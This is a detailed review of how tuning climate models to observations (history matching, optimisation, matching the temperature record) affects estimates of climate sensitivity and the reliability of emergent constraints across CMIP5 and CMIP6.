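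Optimization doesn't always have this effect. The versions that Jackson and colleagues tuned had worse mid-level clouds than the default model, but they also produced more realistic extreme rainfall over the tropical Pacific, which was not a tuning target. Four of the five 14-parameter versions of HadCM3 agreed with estimates of the pre-industrial global temperature, which was also not a target. But several HadCM3 parameters ended up at the edge of the range that experts consider plausible, possibly because they were compensating for faults elsewhere in the model.

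Hourdin and colleagues instead used history matching, which rules out parameter values that make the model miss its targets by too much and keeps the rest. They applied it to the model of the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in Paris. The institute had tuned this model by hand for CMIP6, and the submitted version had an ECS of 4.6 °C. The team varied 18 atmospheric parameters and translated the goals of the hand tuning into 14 numerical targets. Eleven concerned radiation at the top of the atmosphere, globally or by region. The other three were the variability of rain over the seas around Indonesia, the yearly rainfall in the Sahel, and how often more than 50 mm of rain falls in a day.

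Every target had a tolerance, meant to cover errors in the observations and unavoidable faults in the model. For most of the radiation targets it was 5 watts per square metre, slightly more than the satellite's uncertainty of about 4. For the global energy balance it was only 0.5 watts per square metre, and the target was the balance of the hand-tuned version rather than the observed one. The team knew the hand-tuned balance gave a realistic ocean temperature once they connected the atmosphere to the ocean. The rainfall tolerances were 10 percent for the variability and 50 percent for the other two targets.

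The procedure began with 250 random sets of parameter values, each run for two simulated years. From these runs the team built an emulator for every target, which is a statistical model that predicts the target for parameter values nobody has tried and gives an uncertainty for the prediction. An emulator is fast enough to check millions of parameter sets. For each set λ and each target, the team calculated the implausibility

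I(λ) = |E[m(λ)] − m_obs| / √(ε + Var[m(λ)])

where E[m(λ)] is the emulator's prediction, m_obs is the target value, Var[m(λ)] is the variance of the prediction, and ε is the square of the tolerance. The team ruled out a parameter set if I was above 3 for a fixed number of targets, usually three. With a tolerance of 5 watts and a perfect emulator, a radiation target counts against the set once the miss exceeds 15 watts. If the emulator is itself uncertain by 5 watts, the limit rises to about 21, so a poor emulator rules out less.

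The team then drew new parameter sets from those that remained, ran the real model again, and built better emulators in the smaller region. They did this in three waves of 250, 200 and 180 runs, 630 in total, although they say about 800 elsewhere in the paper. None of the runs in the first wave came within three tolerances of every target, but nine did in the second and 14 in the third. Of these 23 versions, the team kept the nine whose energy balance was within 0.5 watts of the hand-tuned version's.

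Calculating ECS properly takes long runs with a full ocean, so Hourdin and colleagues first made a quick estimate for all nine versions. They compared two ten-year runs of the atmosphere, one over an ocean 4 °C warmer, and got estimates of 2.7 to 4.6 °C. They then chose four versions with contrasting estimates and ran each with the ocean for 250 years at constant carbon dioxide and for 150 years after a sudden quadrupling. The ECS values from these runs were between 3.7 and about 5.3 or 5.4 °C (the paper gives both figures), a spread about half that of the CMIP models.

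Two of the four had noticeable defects. One had too little cloud, and the other had a weak Atlantic overturning circulation that was still weakening after 250 years. The remaining two simulated the present climate about as well as the version in CMIP6, and Hourdin and colleagues think the institute could just as easily have submitted either of them. They were also the versions with the lowest and the highest ECS. After carbon dioxide quadrupled, the more sensitive one reached 5.5 °C of warming in year 17 and the less sensitive one in year 65. Maps of the warming at that level were similar, so the two versions differed mostly in how much they warmed and much less in the pattern.

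### Why the results differ

The nine acceptable versions disagreed even before Hourdin and colleagues picked four of them for contrast, though that choice exaggerates the typical disagreement. Quick estimates for all nine spanned 1.9 °C. Nine independent values from a bell curve usually span about three times their standard deviation, so this range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 °C. That is twice the spread of the 14-parameter HadCM3 versions and about six times that of the seven-parameter ones. The quick estimate is crude, and it gave only 3.8 °C for the hand-tuned settings, whose true value is 4.6 °C, but the four full runs spanned nearly as wide a range as the estimates had.

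The search methods could also matter, because an optimizer returns the best fit it can find from each starting point and does not look for versions with an unusual response. Hourdin and colleagues describe a study of another French model, CNRM, in which the researchers did look for such versions by minimizing the mismatch separately for a series of ECS values. They obtained 23 optimized versions that spanned the range of their original ensemble, which suggests that even optimization can leave a wide range of responses. They did not check the result with a full ocean.

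History matching also accepts fits that an optimizer would improve, and a looser tolerance should allow more varied responses. The HadCM3 experiments offer some evidence that tolerance is not the whole explanation. The seven-parameter versions fitted clearly worse than the 14-parameter ones, so they were well short of the model's best possible fit, yet their ECS values were closer together. But unlike the Paris team, Tett and colleagues did not keep versions simply because they fitted well enough. The agreement must break down at some tolerance, since it disappeared when Tett and colleagues removed the observations.

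The number of parameters seems to matter less than which ones they are. Going from seven to 14 raised the spread of ECS in HadCM3 from 0.1 to 0.3 °C. According to the separate sensitivity calculation, nearly all of the increase came from sea-ice brightness, and the uncertainty with the other 13 parameters was about the same as with seven. That explanation cannot apply to the IPSL experiment, which varied no sea-ice parameters. But it had 18 parameters and only 14 targets, so if the targets responded linearly, there would be at least four independent ways to change the parameters without changing any target. HadCM3 had 21 targets and at most 14 parameters, so the same argument doesn't guarantee that any such changes exist there. These changes matter only if they affect the warming, which can't be determined from the number of parameters and targets alone.

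Differences in the targets look like a minor factor. The Paris team had no targets for temperature, humidity or pressure, but Tett and colleagues found that these added little once the targets included rainfall over land, reflected sunlight and net radiation. The Paris targets included the last two, but they covered rainfall over land mainly through the Sahel, with a tolerance of 50 percent, which is a much weaker requirement. Leaving out just land rainfall increased the uncertainty only modestly in HadCM3, though another model might depend on it more.

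This leaves the models' structure, meaning their equations. In HadCM3 the two cloud feedbacks nearly cancelled, and Tett and colleagues warn that their conclusion may depend on this. In the IPSL versions, the differences in ECS came mainly from clouds' effect on sunlight, so the other cloud feedback evidently did not offset it.

Tett and colleagues also tested a structural change by adding equations that let airborne particles alter cloud properties, then retuning the model. The new version matched the targets better than any of the seven-parameter versions, with an error score of 3.9, but its ECS was 2.5 °C instead of about 3.1. This one addition moved ECS further than ten retunings from extreme starting values had. Surprisingly, the total feedback hardly changed. ECS fell because the atmosphere's rapid adjustment to the extra carbon dioxide weakened.

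Structure is therefore the best-supported explanation, though tolerance and the search method probably also contribute. Tett and colleagues expect their result to hold for other models, assuming HadCM3 is not unusual, but the IPSL result is a reason to doubt this. Hourdin and colleagues suggest applying one tuning procedure, with identical targets and tolerances, to several models. Running history matching on HadCM3 and an optimizer on the IPSL model would be a useful start, because it would separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

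### The right radiation from the wrong clouds

*Towards Resolving Equifinality in Aerosol-Cloud Radiative Forcing Through Process-Level Constraints*, an August 2026 preprint by Stanford, Mahfouz and colleagues, shows in detail how model versions that agree about the present can disagree about a response. Equifinality means that several parameter combinations lead to the same observable state. Pollution particles make clouds more reflective and can change how much water they hold, which cools the planet. The preprint studies the strength of this cooling rather than ECS.

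The team used a US Department of Energy model, E3SM, and varied only two parameters. One scales the rate at which cloud droplets merge into the first drizzle, and the other scales the rate at which drizzle drops grow by collecting more droplets. They ran 50 versions with the particle levels of 1850 and of 2010, and built emulators from the results. They used the output of the model's standard version in place of real observations, so they knew the correct answer and no error could come from the model's equations.

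Across all 50 versions, the cooling ranged from zero to about 1 watt per square metre. Requiring the outgoing sunlight and heat to be correct, with an uncertainty of 2 watts each, narrowed this to between 0.75 and 0.95 watts. Much of the narrowing came from excluding versions with almost no clouds or with permanent overcast. The remaining values formed two groups, one near the true value of 0.78 and the other near 0.95. Rare heavy rain and frequent light rain can both give clouds the right average brightness. Some versions with frequent light rain had the stronger cooling because their clouds were thin in 1850 and gained a lot of water when pollution arrived.

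Stanford and colleagues then added a requirement on the amount of water in the clouds. This eliminated the false group when the water was known to within 5 or 20 percent, but not 50 percent. Requiring the correct rates of drizzle formation and growth eliminated it at every level of uncertainty. But satellites cannot measure those rates, and observable substitutes, such as how often it rains, did not fully solve the problem at the larger uncertainties. The test involved only two parameters and no errors in the equations, so it was close to the easiest possible case. The team expects the problem to be worse in models with many parameters.

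### Shared or separate

The HadCM3 result resembles shared-process tuning. The adjustments that brought rainfall and radiation into agreement did the same for warming, and the agreement disappeared when the team removed the observations. The IPSL result is closer to separate-process tuning, because versions that match the present about equally well still give widely different forecasts. The comparison is inexact because history matching discards versions instead of adjusting them, and Hourdin and colleagues made their quick estimate of ECS only for the nine survivors and the hand-tuned settings. The ruled-out versions may have differed even more, in which case matching the observations narrowed the forecast somewhat. The preprint is a mixed case, since matching the radiation excluded most of the wrong responses but left a second group that even a perfect match would not rule out.

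The difference affects the search for emergent constraints in a CMIP set, because each group usually submits one version of its model. If every model were like IPSL's, with a spread of about 0.6 °C among acceptable versions, the choice of version would account for more than a third of the variance in ECS across CMIP6, where the spread is about 1 °C. A predictor that the groups had already matched could not explain that part, so its correlation with ECS could not exceed about 0.8. If every model were like HadCM3, the choice of version would account for at most a tenth of the variance, and nearly all the disagreement would come from the equations.

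Tett and colleagues also tested whether their cost function could predict the long-term response to quadrupled carbon dioxide across the CMIP models. Its correlation with that response was 0.04 in CMIP5 and −0.44 in CMIP6, the latter just significant at the lenient 10 percent level. A good overall match to the present atmosphere is therefore little help in judging which of two different models has the more realistic sensitivity, even though it tightly constrained the response of HadCM3.

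### Testing published constraints in a tuned model

More specific predictors might do better, and a tuned ensemble of one model is a good way to test them. Any correlation in such an ensemble must come from the parameters, and researchers can check whether the clouds change as the constraint assumes. Wagman and Jackson did this in *A Test of Emergent Constraints on Cloud Feedback and Climate Sensitivity* (2018), using a calibrated ensemble of CAM, the same model version that Jackson's team had tuned ten years earlier.

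They tested two published constraints. Fasullo and Trenberth proposed the first, which uses relative humidity in the tropics, measured either in the moist zone where air converges and rises or in the dry zones where it sinks. Sherwood and co-workers proposed the second, which uses how strongly air mixes within the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere. They reasoned that this mixing dries out the layer of low clouds, and does so faster as the climate warms, so a model with strong mixing today should lose more low cloud and warm more. The mixing index has two parts, one for the motions that the model calculates on its grid and one for the smaller motions that it parameterizes.

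Humidity in the moist zone and the parameterized part of the mixing both correlated positively with ECS. The part of the mixing calculated on the grid correlated positively with ECS only among versions where it exceeded a threshold. So tuning had not removed every relation between the present climate and ECS, at least in an ensemble whose versions still differed in humidity and mixing.

The correlations held up better than the explanations proposed for them. Wagman and Jackson found that moist-zone humidity and parameterized mixing were each associated with a different geographical pattern of change in how much sunlight tropical clouds reflect. Neither was linked to the kind of cloud response its proposers had described. The correlation might therefore be a by-product of how this model's parameters happen to affect both quantities. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) describe a similar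 risk in sets of different models, where shared assumptions can produce a strong relation and an overconfident forecast.

Wagman and Jackson found that the observed overall mixing index and the observed humidity in the dry zones each narrowed and raised their ensemble's estimate of ECS. They suspected that the narrowing was spurious in both cases, because the physical mechanisms were poorly understood and the simulated dry-zone humidity was also biased. They also cautioned that results from one model may not apply to others. Without a known mechanism, a developer cannot tell in advance whether matching the observed mixing would be shared-process or separate-process tuning.

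## Matching the observed temperature record

The physical mechanism is much clearer when the predictor is past warming. A model that has warmed too much since the 1970s has probably responded too strongly to greenhouse gases. Those gases are still accumulating, so the model will probably also warm too much in future. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021) call this "bias persistence" in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*. The predictor and the response are both warming under a gradually increasing forcing (an outside change to the planet's energy budget), so the relation between them depends relatively little on how the models represent clouds. Sanderson and colleagues see the main danger as an error that many models share and that affects the past and the future differently, such as a forcing that most of them leave out in one period.

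Every developer also knows the observed warming in advance. A group can match it by correcting the model's sensitivity, which should improve the forecast, or by changing how strongly air pollution cools the simulated planet, which provides no information about the response to carbon dioxide.

### Forecasting from recent warming

Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models*, compared each model's warming trend from 1981 to 2014 with its transient climate response (TCR) and found a correlation of 0.74 across the CMIP6 models. They estimated a TCR of 1.60 °C from the observed trend, with a likely range (the middle two thirds of the probability) of 1.20 to 1.99 °C. The models' median TCR was 1.95 °C, with a likely range of 1.55 to 2.55 °C. Extending the period to 2017 raised the estimate from observations to 1.71 °C, mainly because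 natural variability in the Pacific had slowed the observed warming in the shorter period. Seven of the ten models with an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C had recent trends inconsistent with the observations.

Nijsse, Cox and Williamson (2020), in *Emergent constraints on transient climate response (TCR) and equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS)*, derived the relation from a simple energy balance. Over a few decades the upper ocean nearly keeps up with the forcing while the deep ocean barely warms, so

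F = (λ + κ)·T

where F is the forcing, T is the warming, λ is the extra energy that the planet loses to space per degree, and κ is the energy that the deep ocean takes up per degree. If F₂ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, then TCR is F₂/(λ + κ). Dividing one equation by the other gives

TCR = (F₂/F)·T

If all models had the same forcing, TCR would be proportional to past warming. Nijsse and colleagues used the warming between 1975–1985 and 2009–2019 in 127 runs of 26 CMIP6 models and estimated a TCR of 1.68 °C, with a likely range of 1.3 to 2.1 °C. The CMIP5 models gave much the same result.

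ECS is harder to estimate this way because it equals F₂/λ and doesn't depend on the ocean. Combining the formulas gives ECS = TCR/(1 − e·TCR), where e is κ/F₂ and averages 0.24 per degree in the CMIP6 models. The denominator shrinks as TCR grows, so a modest difference in TCR produces a large difference in ECS. Nijsse and colleagues obtained a likely range of 1.9 to 3.4 °C, but it depended heavily on the period they chose. A 2019 constraint by Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen gave a 5 to 95 percent range of 1.72 to 4.12 °C from CMIP5. For a similar period, Nijsse and colleagues got 0.70 to 8.41 °C after correcting a coding error and removing an unphysical part of the curve.

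The formulas also show that the same tuning can be shared for one response and separate for another. If a developer matches past warming by changing how much heat the deep ocean absorbs, TCR changes along with the warming, but ECS stays the same.

### Two ways to get the same warming

Forcing in fact differs between models, mostly because of aerosols, the airborne particles that come partly from burning fuel. They reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and scientists know the size of this cooling much less well than the warming from greenhouse gases. Let G be the greenhouse forcing and A the amount that aerosols offset. Past warming is then

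T = TCR·(G − A)/F₂

In two imaginary models, doubling carbon dioxide adds 4 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases had added 1.6 watts by 1980 and have now added 3.2. Model A has a TCR of 1.5 °C and aerosols that offset 0.8 watts. Model B has a TCR of 2.25 °C and aerosols that offset 1.6 watts. In both, the aerosol cooling had reached full strength by 1980. The last two rows of the table show the warming when greenhouse forcing reaches 5.6 watts. The ECS values assume the average ocean of the CMIP6 models.

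| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TCR (°C) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| ECS (°C) | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Warming by 1980 (°C) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Warming by today (°C) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Future warming, same aerosols (°C) | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| Future warming, no aerosols (°C) | 2.1 | 3.15 |

Both models have warmed by 0.9 °C, but they project different future warming, especially if aerosol pollution falls. Suppose a developer starts with B's sensitivity and A's aerosols. Her model has warmed by 1.35 °C, 50% more than observed. She can match the record by lowering the sensitivity, which gives model A, or by doubling the aerosol cooling, which gives model B. TCR and ECS measure warming from carbon dioxide alone, so when either is the response, lowering the sensitivity is shared-process tuning and strengthening the aerosol cooling is separate-process tuning.

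The two models can still be told apart by when they warmed. Since 1980, A has warmed by 0.6 °C and B by 0.9 °C, in proportion to their TCRs, because the aerosol cooling did not change. This is why researchers start their constraints in the 1970s or 1980s. Tokarska and colleagues found that aerosols changed the average CMIP6 trend after 1981 by only −0.01 °C per decade, compared with an observed warming of about 0.19 °C per decade. They give E3SM1, UKESM1 and GFDL-CM4 as examples of models whose feedbacks and aerosol cooling are both too strong. Such models can come close to the observed total warming, but they warm too little before 1980 and too much afterwards.

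Tokarska and colleagues also tested whether offsetting errors could have produced the relation by chance. They removed the global average trend from each model's map of recent warming and examined the remaining regional pattern, such as the extra warming in the Arctic and over land. The strength of that pattern correlated with TCR almost as well as the global trend did, with a correlation of 0.71 in CMIP6. This supports the view that the trend reflects real differences in feedbacks.

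### The same present climate with different past warming

Developers can change a model's aerosol cooling substantially without disturbing its present-day climate. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy showed this in *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model and their impact*, using CM3, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). They built two alternative versions, CM3w and CM3c, by giving uncertain cloud parameters different but plausible values that still produced the desired radiation balance.

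Golaz and colleagues ran the versions from 1860 to 2005. The simulated climates of 1981–2000 were nearly indistinguishable, but the twentieth-century warming was very different, and the version that warmed most agreed best with observations. They report that the warming differed because the aerosols' effect on clouds differed, by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre. By the formula above, a difference of that size changes the warming of a model with a TCR of 2 °C by 0.6 °C.

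A group that has finished tuning its present-day radiation may still have several versions of its model to choose from. If it picks the one that best matches twentieth-century temperatures, it is largely choosing the strength of its aerosol effect. That would be separate-process tuning, unless the same cloud parameters also change climate sensitivity.

### How often modellers aim at the record

Kiehl pointed out in 2007 that models can match the observed warming by combining high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling, or low sensitivity with weak aerosol cooling. Song, Werapitiya and colleagues, in *Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record*, cite his paper among several that found this pattern across coupled climate models. Models whose clouds amplify warming more also tend to have stronger aerosol cooling.

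Tuning to the record would produce this pattern, but there is little direct evidence that most groups did so. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, think modelling centres in general were unlikely to have explicitly tuned their historical simulations. They cite work by Forster and co-workers that found fewer signs of deliberate compensation in more recent models than Kiehl's results had suggested.

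Modellers disagree about whether to tune to twentieth-century warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that in the 2014 poll of 23 centres, 35 percent (about eight centres) called it an important target and 30 percent (about seven) said they would not consider it at all. Hourdin and colleagues add that 21 percent (about five) adjusted parameters using simulations of the twentieth century. They warn of a self-selection bias, since the groups that answered were attending a meeting about tuning. Mauritsen and Roeckner also cite Zhao and co-workers, who describe how GFDL considered the temperature record when tuning both aerosol forcing and sensitivity.

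The 21 percent probably understates the record's influence. Song and colleagues describe Wang and co-workers' suggestion that tuning can also be implicit. A group may revise its model's physics when the sensitivity looks unrealistic, even if it never adjusts a parameter to match past warming, and the developers might not call that tuning.

### Lowering the sensitivity of one model

The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology openly tuned to the temperature record. Its CMIP5 model had an ECS of 3.5 °C and warmed more than the real world in the twentieth century. The developers later found programming errors in the atmosphere component that affected energy conservation and the treatment of partial cloud cover. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that the corrected version had an ECS of about 7 °C, because tropical low clouds dissipated quickly as the model warmed.

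The developers didn't want to undo the corrections, and at that time they had no adjustable aerosol cooling to offset the extra warming, so they decided to lower the sensitivity. They aimed for an ECS of 3 °C, discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C, and would probably have rejected anything below 2 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner say this target reflected the team's collective experience as of 2014. The team had not calculated in any depth which sensitivity was needed to match the warming record, or what the Earth's true sensitivity was.

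A full ECS calculation would have taken weeks to months. The team therefore used an overnight test with a warmer ocean, like the one that Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues later ran on the Paris model. It gave λ for each version, and the team used the ratio to scale the known ECS of the old model:

ECS ≈ 3.5 °C × λ(old)/λ(new)

In the corrected version, λ had roughly halved, so the estimated ECS doubled. For one intermediate version, the shortcut gave nearly 5 °C, close to the 4.8 °C from a full simulation.

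By far the most effective parameter was the rate at which rising air in shallow clouds mixes with its surroundings. The developers increased it tenfold in their first tests. With weak mixing, nearly all of the low cloud was in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, a layer that dries out as the climate warms. Stronger mixing moistened the layer above, at about 1 to 3 km, and allowed clouds to form there too. In a warmer climate, the cloud gained in the upper layer then largely offset the cloud lost in the lower one.

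This adjustment did not make other aspects of the model worse, so the developers had little reason to prefer one setting to the other based on how well the model simulated the present climate. Earlier work on the same family of models had found that the usual tuning parameters hardly affected sensitivity. The corrections to the code had evidently changed that, so findings from one version of a model may not hold for others.

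Two other controls were less convenient. The humidity at which clouds begin to form also affected rainfall over tropical land. The other control was the amount of ice a cloud needs before its ice crystals start to grow at the expense of liquid droplets. More cloud ice in the present climate lowered the sensitivity, because warming then turned more of it into liquid, and liquid clouds reflect more sunlight. But icier clouds also let in more summer sunlight at high latitudes, which made it hard to maintain enough Arctic sea ice.

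The finished model had an ECS of about 2.8 °C and matched the observed warming over the past century very closely. Mauritsen and Roeckner also considered keeping a high sensitivity and offsetting it with strong aerosol cooling, but found that this would have made the simulated temperatures too low in the second half of the twentieth century, much as in model B.

This was shared-process tuning, because the developers changed how clouds respond to warming. They adjusted the total response but did not constrain the individual feedbacks, so an error in one could still offset an error in another.

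### Counting the tuned model as evidence

The tuned model can still help to establish how past warming and sensitivity are related. When its developers lowered the sensitivity, the model's physics no longer produced the excess warming, which fits the relation well. The model is much weaker evidence that the real ECS is close to 3 °C, because the developers had chosen that value beforehand. A researcher who notes that the models matching the record have ECS values clustered around 3 °C would be treating the developers' judgement as a finding.

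The regressions behind emergent constraints assume that each model is an independent data point, as Williamson and colleagues point out. One tuned model among 26 does little harm. But if every group in the worked example with p, q and s adjusts p until Y is within a small error of a common target, with a spread of 0.2, the correlation between X and Y falls from 0.80 to 0.33, and the slope from 0.64 to 0.09.

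If the target was too high by 0.5, the new line gives a forecast of 0.44 at the observed value of X, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The untuned models would have given a forecast of zero with a standard deviation of 0.54. The tuned models' forecast therefore includes most of the developers' mistake, and its error bar is about a third as wide. An attentive researcher's only warning would be that the models overshoot the observed X by 0.6 on average.

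The CMIP6 models had not converged in this way. Nijsse and colleagues count 12 of 34 with an ECS above 4.5 °C, and they think the wide spread helps determine the shape of the relation.

### Compensation without tuning

High sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can occur together across models without tuning to the temperature record, although such tuning is an obvious possible explanation. Song and colleagues found the pattern in an ensemble that nobody had tuned to the record. They used 262 versions of CAM6, each with different values for 45 parameters. CAM6 is a newer version of the American atmosphere model that Jackson's team had tuned. They excluded 45 versions that produced far too much ice cloud over the tropics.

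They measured the cloud feedback with the same kind of warmer-ocean test, and measured the aerosols' effect on clouds by comparing present-day emissions with 1850 levels. Versions whose clouds amplified warming more tended to have stronger aerosol cooling, though with considerable scatter.

Song and colleagues explain this by precipitation efficiency, the rate of rain and snowfall divided by the amount of water in the clouds. The large-scale circulation requires a certain amount of precipitation, so a model version with inefficient clouds must hold more cloud water to produce it. These thicker clouds are already bright, so adding water changes little about how much sunlight they reflect.

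Inefficient clouds also gain more water than efficient ones, both when pollution increases and when the climate warms. The saturation of their brightness damps the response to pollution so strongly that the aerosol cooling ends up weaker than with efficient clouds. It damps the response to warming less, so the clouds still reflect more sunlight as the planet warms, which limits the warming. Versions with inefficient clouds therefore combine weak aerosol cooling with low sensitivity, like model A, and versions with efficient clouds resemble model B.

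In CAM6 the efficiency depends mostly on the formula for how cloud droplets merge into rain:

rate = a·qᵇ·N⁻ᶜ

Here q is the amount of cloud water, N is the number of droplets, and a, b and c are uncertain parameters. Stanford and colleagues varied the same process in their experiment with E3SM. Many climate models use this type of formula, so the mechanism may well operate in other models too.

The evidence has limits. Song and colleagues ran only the atmosphere and land, kept the winds close to observations in the aerosol runs, and focused on latitudes between 50° and 80°, though they say using the whole globe made little difference. Clouds in CAM6 also gain more water than those in most other CMIP6 models. Even if the mechanism is general, tuning could also contribute to the pattern in the CMIP sets.

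Compensation, whatever its cause, makes the temperature record less informative. Song and colleagues showed this with FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates only global averages. They drew three sets of 1,000 pairs of values for aerosol forcing and cloud feedback, each set with a different correlation between the two, and kept the pairs that reproduced the observed warming of 0.95 to 1.20 °C between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020. In the set where strong aerosol cooling tended to accompany strong feedback, 42 percent of the pairs matched the record, compared with 28 percent in the set with no correlation and 24 percent in the set with the opposite correlation.

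Before the comparison with observations, the compensating pairs also gave a narrower range of future warming than the other sets. Afterward their range was wider, because the comparison eliminated fewer of them. This test used warming since the nineteenth century, which includes the decades when aerosol cooling was growing. Starting in about 1980 should avoid much of the problem, whether the compensation comes from tuning or from cloud physics, because aerosol cooling that stays constant cannot offset the faster warming caused by a high sensitivity.

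## Whether tuning has weakened constraints in the model archives

Experiments on single models show how tuning can change a forecast, but not whether it has weakened any constraint that researchers use. Testing that requires comparing successive CMIP archives to see whether constraints weakened after modellers tuned their models to the predictor.

### A warning about convergence

A published constraint could itself cause such damage if modelling groups steer new models towards its range, as Williamson and colleagues fear. Researchers could then no longer re-test the constraint, and errors in the older models could pass into the new ones through the old estimate.

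Their example of the nitrogen cycle shows how an old error could survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older models leave out nitrogen, and that a constraint based on them leads to a published estimate that plants will store an extra 100 billion tonnes of carbon in response to rising carbon dioxide. When a group adds the nitrogen cycle to its model, the shortage of nitrogen cuts the extra storage to 70 billion tonnes, which looks too low compared with the published estimate. The group can get back to 100 billion tonnes by making the fertilizing effect of carbon dioxide 43 percent stronger.

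If the true figure is 70, the group's figure was right before the adjustment. Once several groups have done the same, the new models will agree with the old constraint, and a researcher who checks may take this as confirmation. The two errors also cancel only where nitrogen is as scarce as the group assumed in its adjustment. On heavily fertilized farmland, the model would overestimate the extra growth by up to 43 percent.

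Williamson and colleagues had seen no case of this, and their review encourages modellers to use constraints more, by finding which parameterizations cause the spread in a predictor and improving them. They count only three constraints, including the one on snow albedo, for which this analysis had been done. The advice is compatible with the warning, because improving a process is different from tuning a model to give a particular forecast. But a group with a deadline may find it quicker to adjust a parameter until the forecast looks right.

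### From CMIP5 to CMIP6

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, recalculated 11 published constraints on ECS with both CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. All but one of the predictors have some connection with clouds. Eight of the correlations were significant at the 5 percent level in CMIP5. In CMIP6 only five were, and the constrained ranges of ECS were 51 percent wider on average.

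The models' ECS range widened from 2.1–4.7 °C in CMIP5 to 1.8–5.6 °C in CMIP6, so the convergence that Williamson and colleagues feared did not happen for ECS. If groups had been steering towards published estimates, the range should have narrowed.

The wider range also explains much of the weakening. The spread of ECS rose from about 0.7 to 1 °C, which doubled the variance. If a predictor still explained the same amount of variance, its share of the total, r², would halve. For the three strongest constraints in CMIP5, r² fell from about 0.4 to between 0.12 and 0.18. Halving would have brought it to about 0.2, so most of the drop could have happened even if these predictors explained as much variance as before.

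Schlund and colleagues think changes in how the models represent clouds are the likely cause. They cite Zelinka and co-workers, who traced the high sensitivities in CMIP6 partly to clouds over the Southern Ocean. In earlier generations, most of the differences between models in cloud feedback came from subtropical regions where air sinks. Clouds in the new models also contain more water that stays liquid below freezing, which leaves less ice to melt into reflective droplets as the climate warms.

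*Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?* (Lutsko, 2020) describes a similar loss. Across 18 CMIP5 models, the local relation between clouds and surface temperature predicted ECS well in a few regions, most clearly around Hawaii. In CMIP6 this predictive skill disappeared, apart from some hints of it in the Southern Ocean. Lutsko suggests that CMIP6 may contain two kinds of highly sensitive model, one driven by subtropical clouds and the other by Southern Ocean clouds, alongside models with low sensitivity. If so, a predictor that measures clouds in only one of these regions will misestimate the sensitivity of some highly sensitive models. Lutsko concludes that such constraints may be harder to develop for CMIP6, but not that the CMIP5 constraints were wrong.

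The r² of three other constraints fell from between 0.18 and 0.33 to 0.01 or less, which a doubled variance cannot explain. Tuning may be the cause, but the dates make it unlikely that modellers were reacting to the published constraints. Two of the three date from 2017 and 2018, probably too late to influence many CMIP6 models. The oldest of the 11, which Volodin proposed in 2008, kept about half of its r² and remained significant.

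Modellers could still have matched a predictor without having heard of the constraint. The best candidate is the last of these three, which uses errors in rainfall over the southeastern Pacific. Many CMIP5 models produce a spurious second band of tropical rain there, and developers would want to correct it anyway. Schlund and colleagues list each model's predictor values in an appendix, so researchers could check whether the spread shrank. They discuss the averages instead, reporting that average ECS rose without a systematic change in the predictors that could explain it, and suggest that new feedbacks had appeared. Widespread tuning to the observations would probably have shifted at least some of the predictor averages, unless they were already close to the observed values.

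Chance is also a serious possibility. One of the 11 constraints, by Zhai and co-workers, uses the response of low clouds over the subtropical ocean to seasonal changes in sea temperature. In the CMIP5 models the original study used, r² was 0.38. When Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models, r² fell to 0.05, and in CMIP6 it rose to 0.62, the highest of any constraint. Modellers' reactions to the constraint cannot explain a drop within one generation of models, so evidently the choice of models alone can make a correlation appear or disappear.

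Modellers know the observed temperature record better than any other predictor, yet the constraint based on it has not weakened. Schlund and colleagues point out that Tokarska's team got similar results for the transient climate response from CMIP5 and CMIP6. The Max Planck Institute had deliberately tuned its CMIP6 model to this record, but any other groups that did the same were too few to remove the relation.

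The next archive, CMIP7, may be a harder test. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, a later paper led by Williamson, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for ECS in 2021, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, although the range of the models had grown. Groups preparing models for CMIP7 have this narrower range, which the CMIP6 developers lacked, and they also know that some CMIP6 models drew criticism as too sensitive.

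### Snow albedo feedback in CMIP6

Model developers could reasonably have ignored many of the constraints on ECS, because researchers disagree about the mechanisms behind them. The snow albedo constraint is a better test of whether developers act on published constraints, because its mechanism is simple and Hall and Qu asked them in 2006 to correct the predictor.

Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found that the constraint was as strong in CMIP6 as in past generations. The spread of the seasonal predictor was largely unchanged from CMIP5. A few models that simulated snow cover and surface albedo poorly kept the spread wide, which hid some improvement in many of the others. In slides with the same title, Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2020) had said more bluntly that model development had not reduced the spread.

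The correlation survived in this case because the models still differed in X. Modellers hadn't matched the predictor some 14 years after the constraint appeared, so the case provides little evidence about what would happen if they did. It does suggest that publishing a constraint, even a well-explained one, puts only weak pressure on developers. They can adjust snow albedo, and most centres in the 2014 poll did so at least occasionally. But the brightness of snowy land also depends on how much of the snow the model's trees hide, so correcting the seasonal ratio may require work on the vegetation as well.

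The improvement in many of the models could still weaken the constraint later. When most points lie close together, a correlation depends heavily on the few that don't. If the groups with the worst snow simulations correct them for CMIP7, r² could fall sharply even though the mechanism is still sound.

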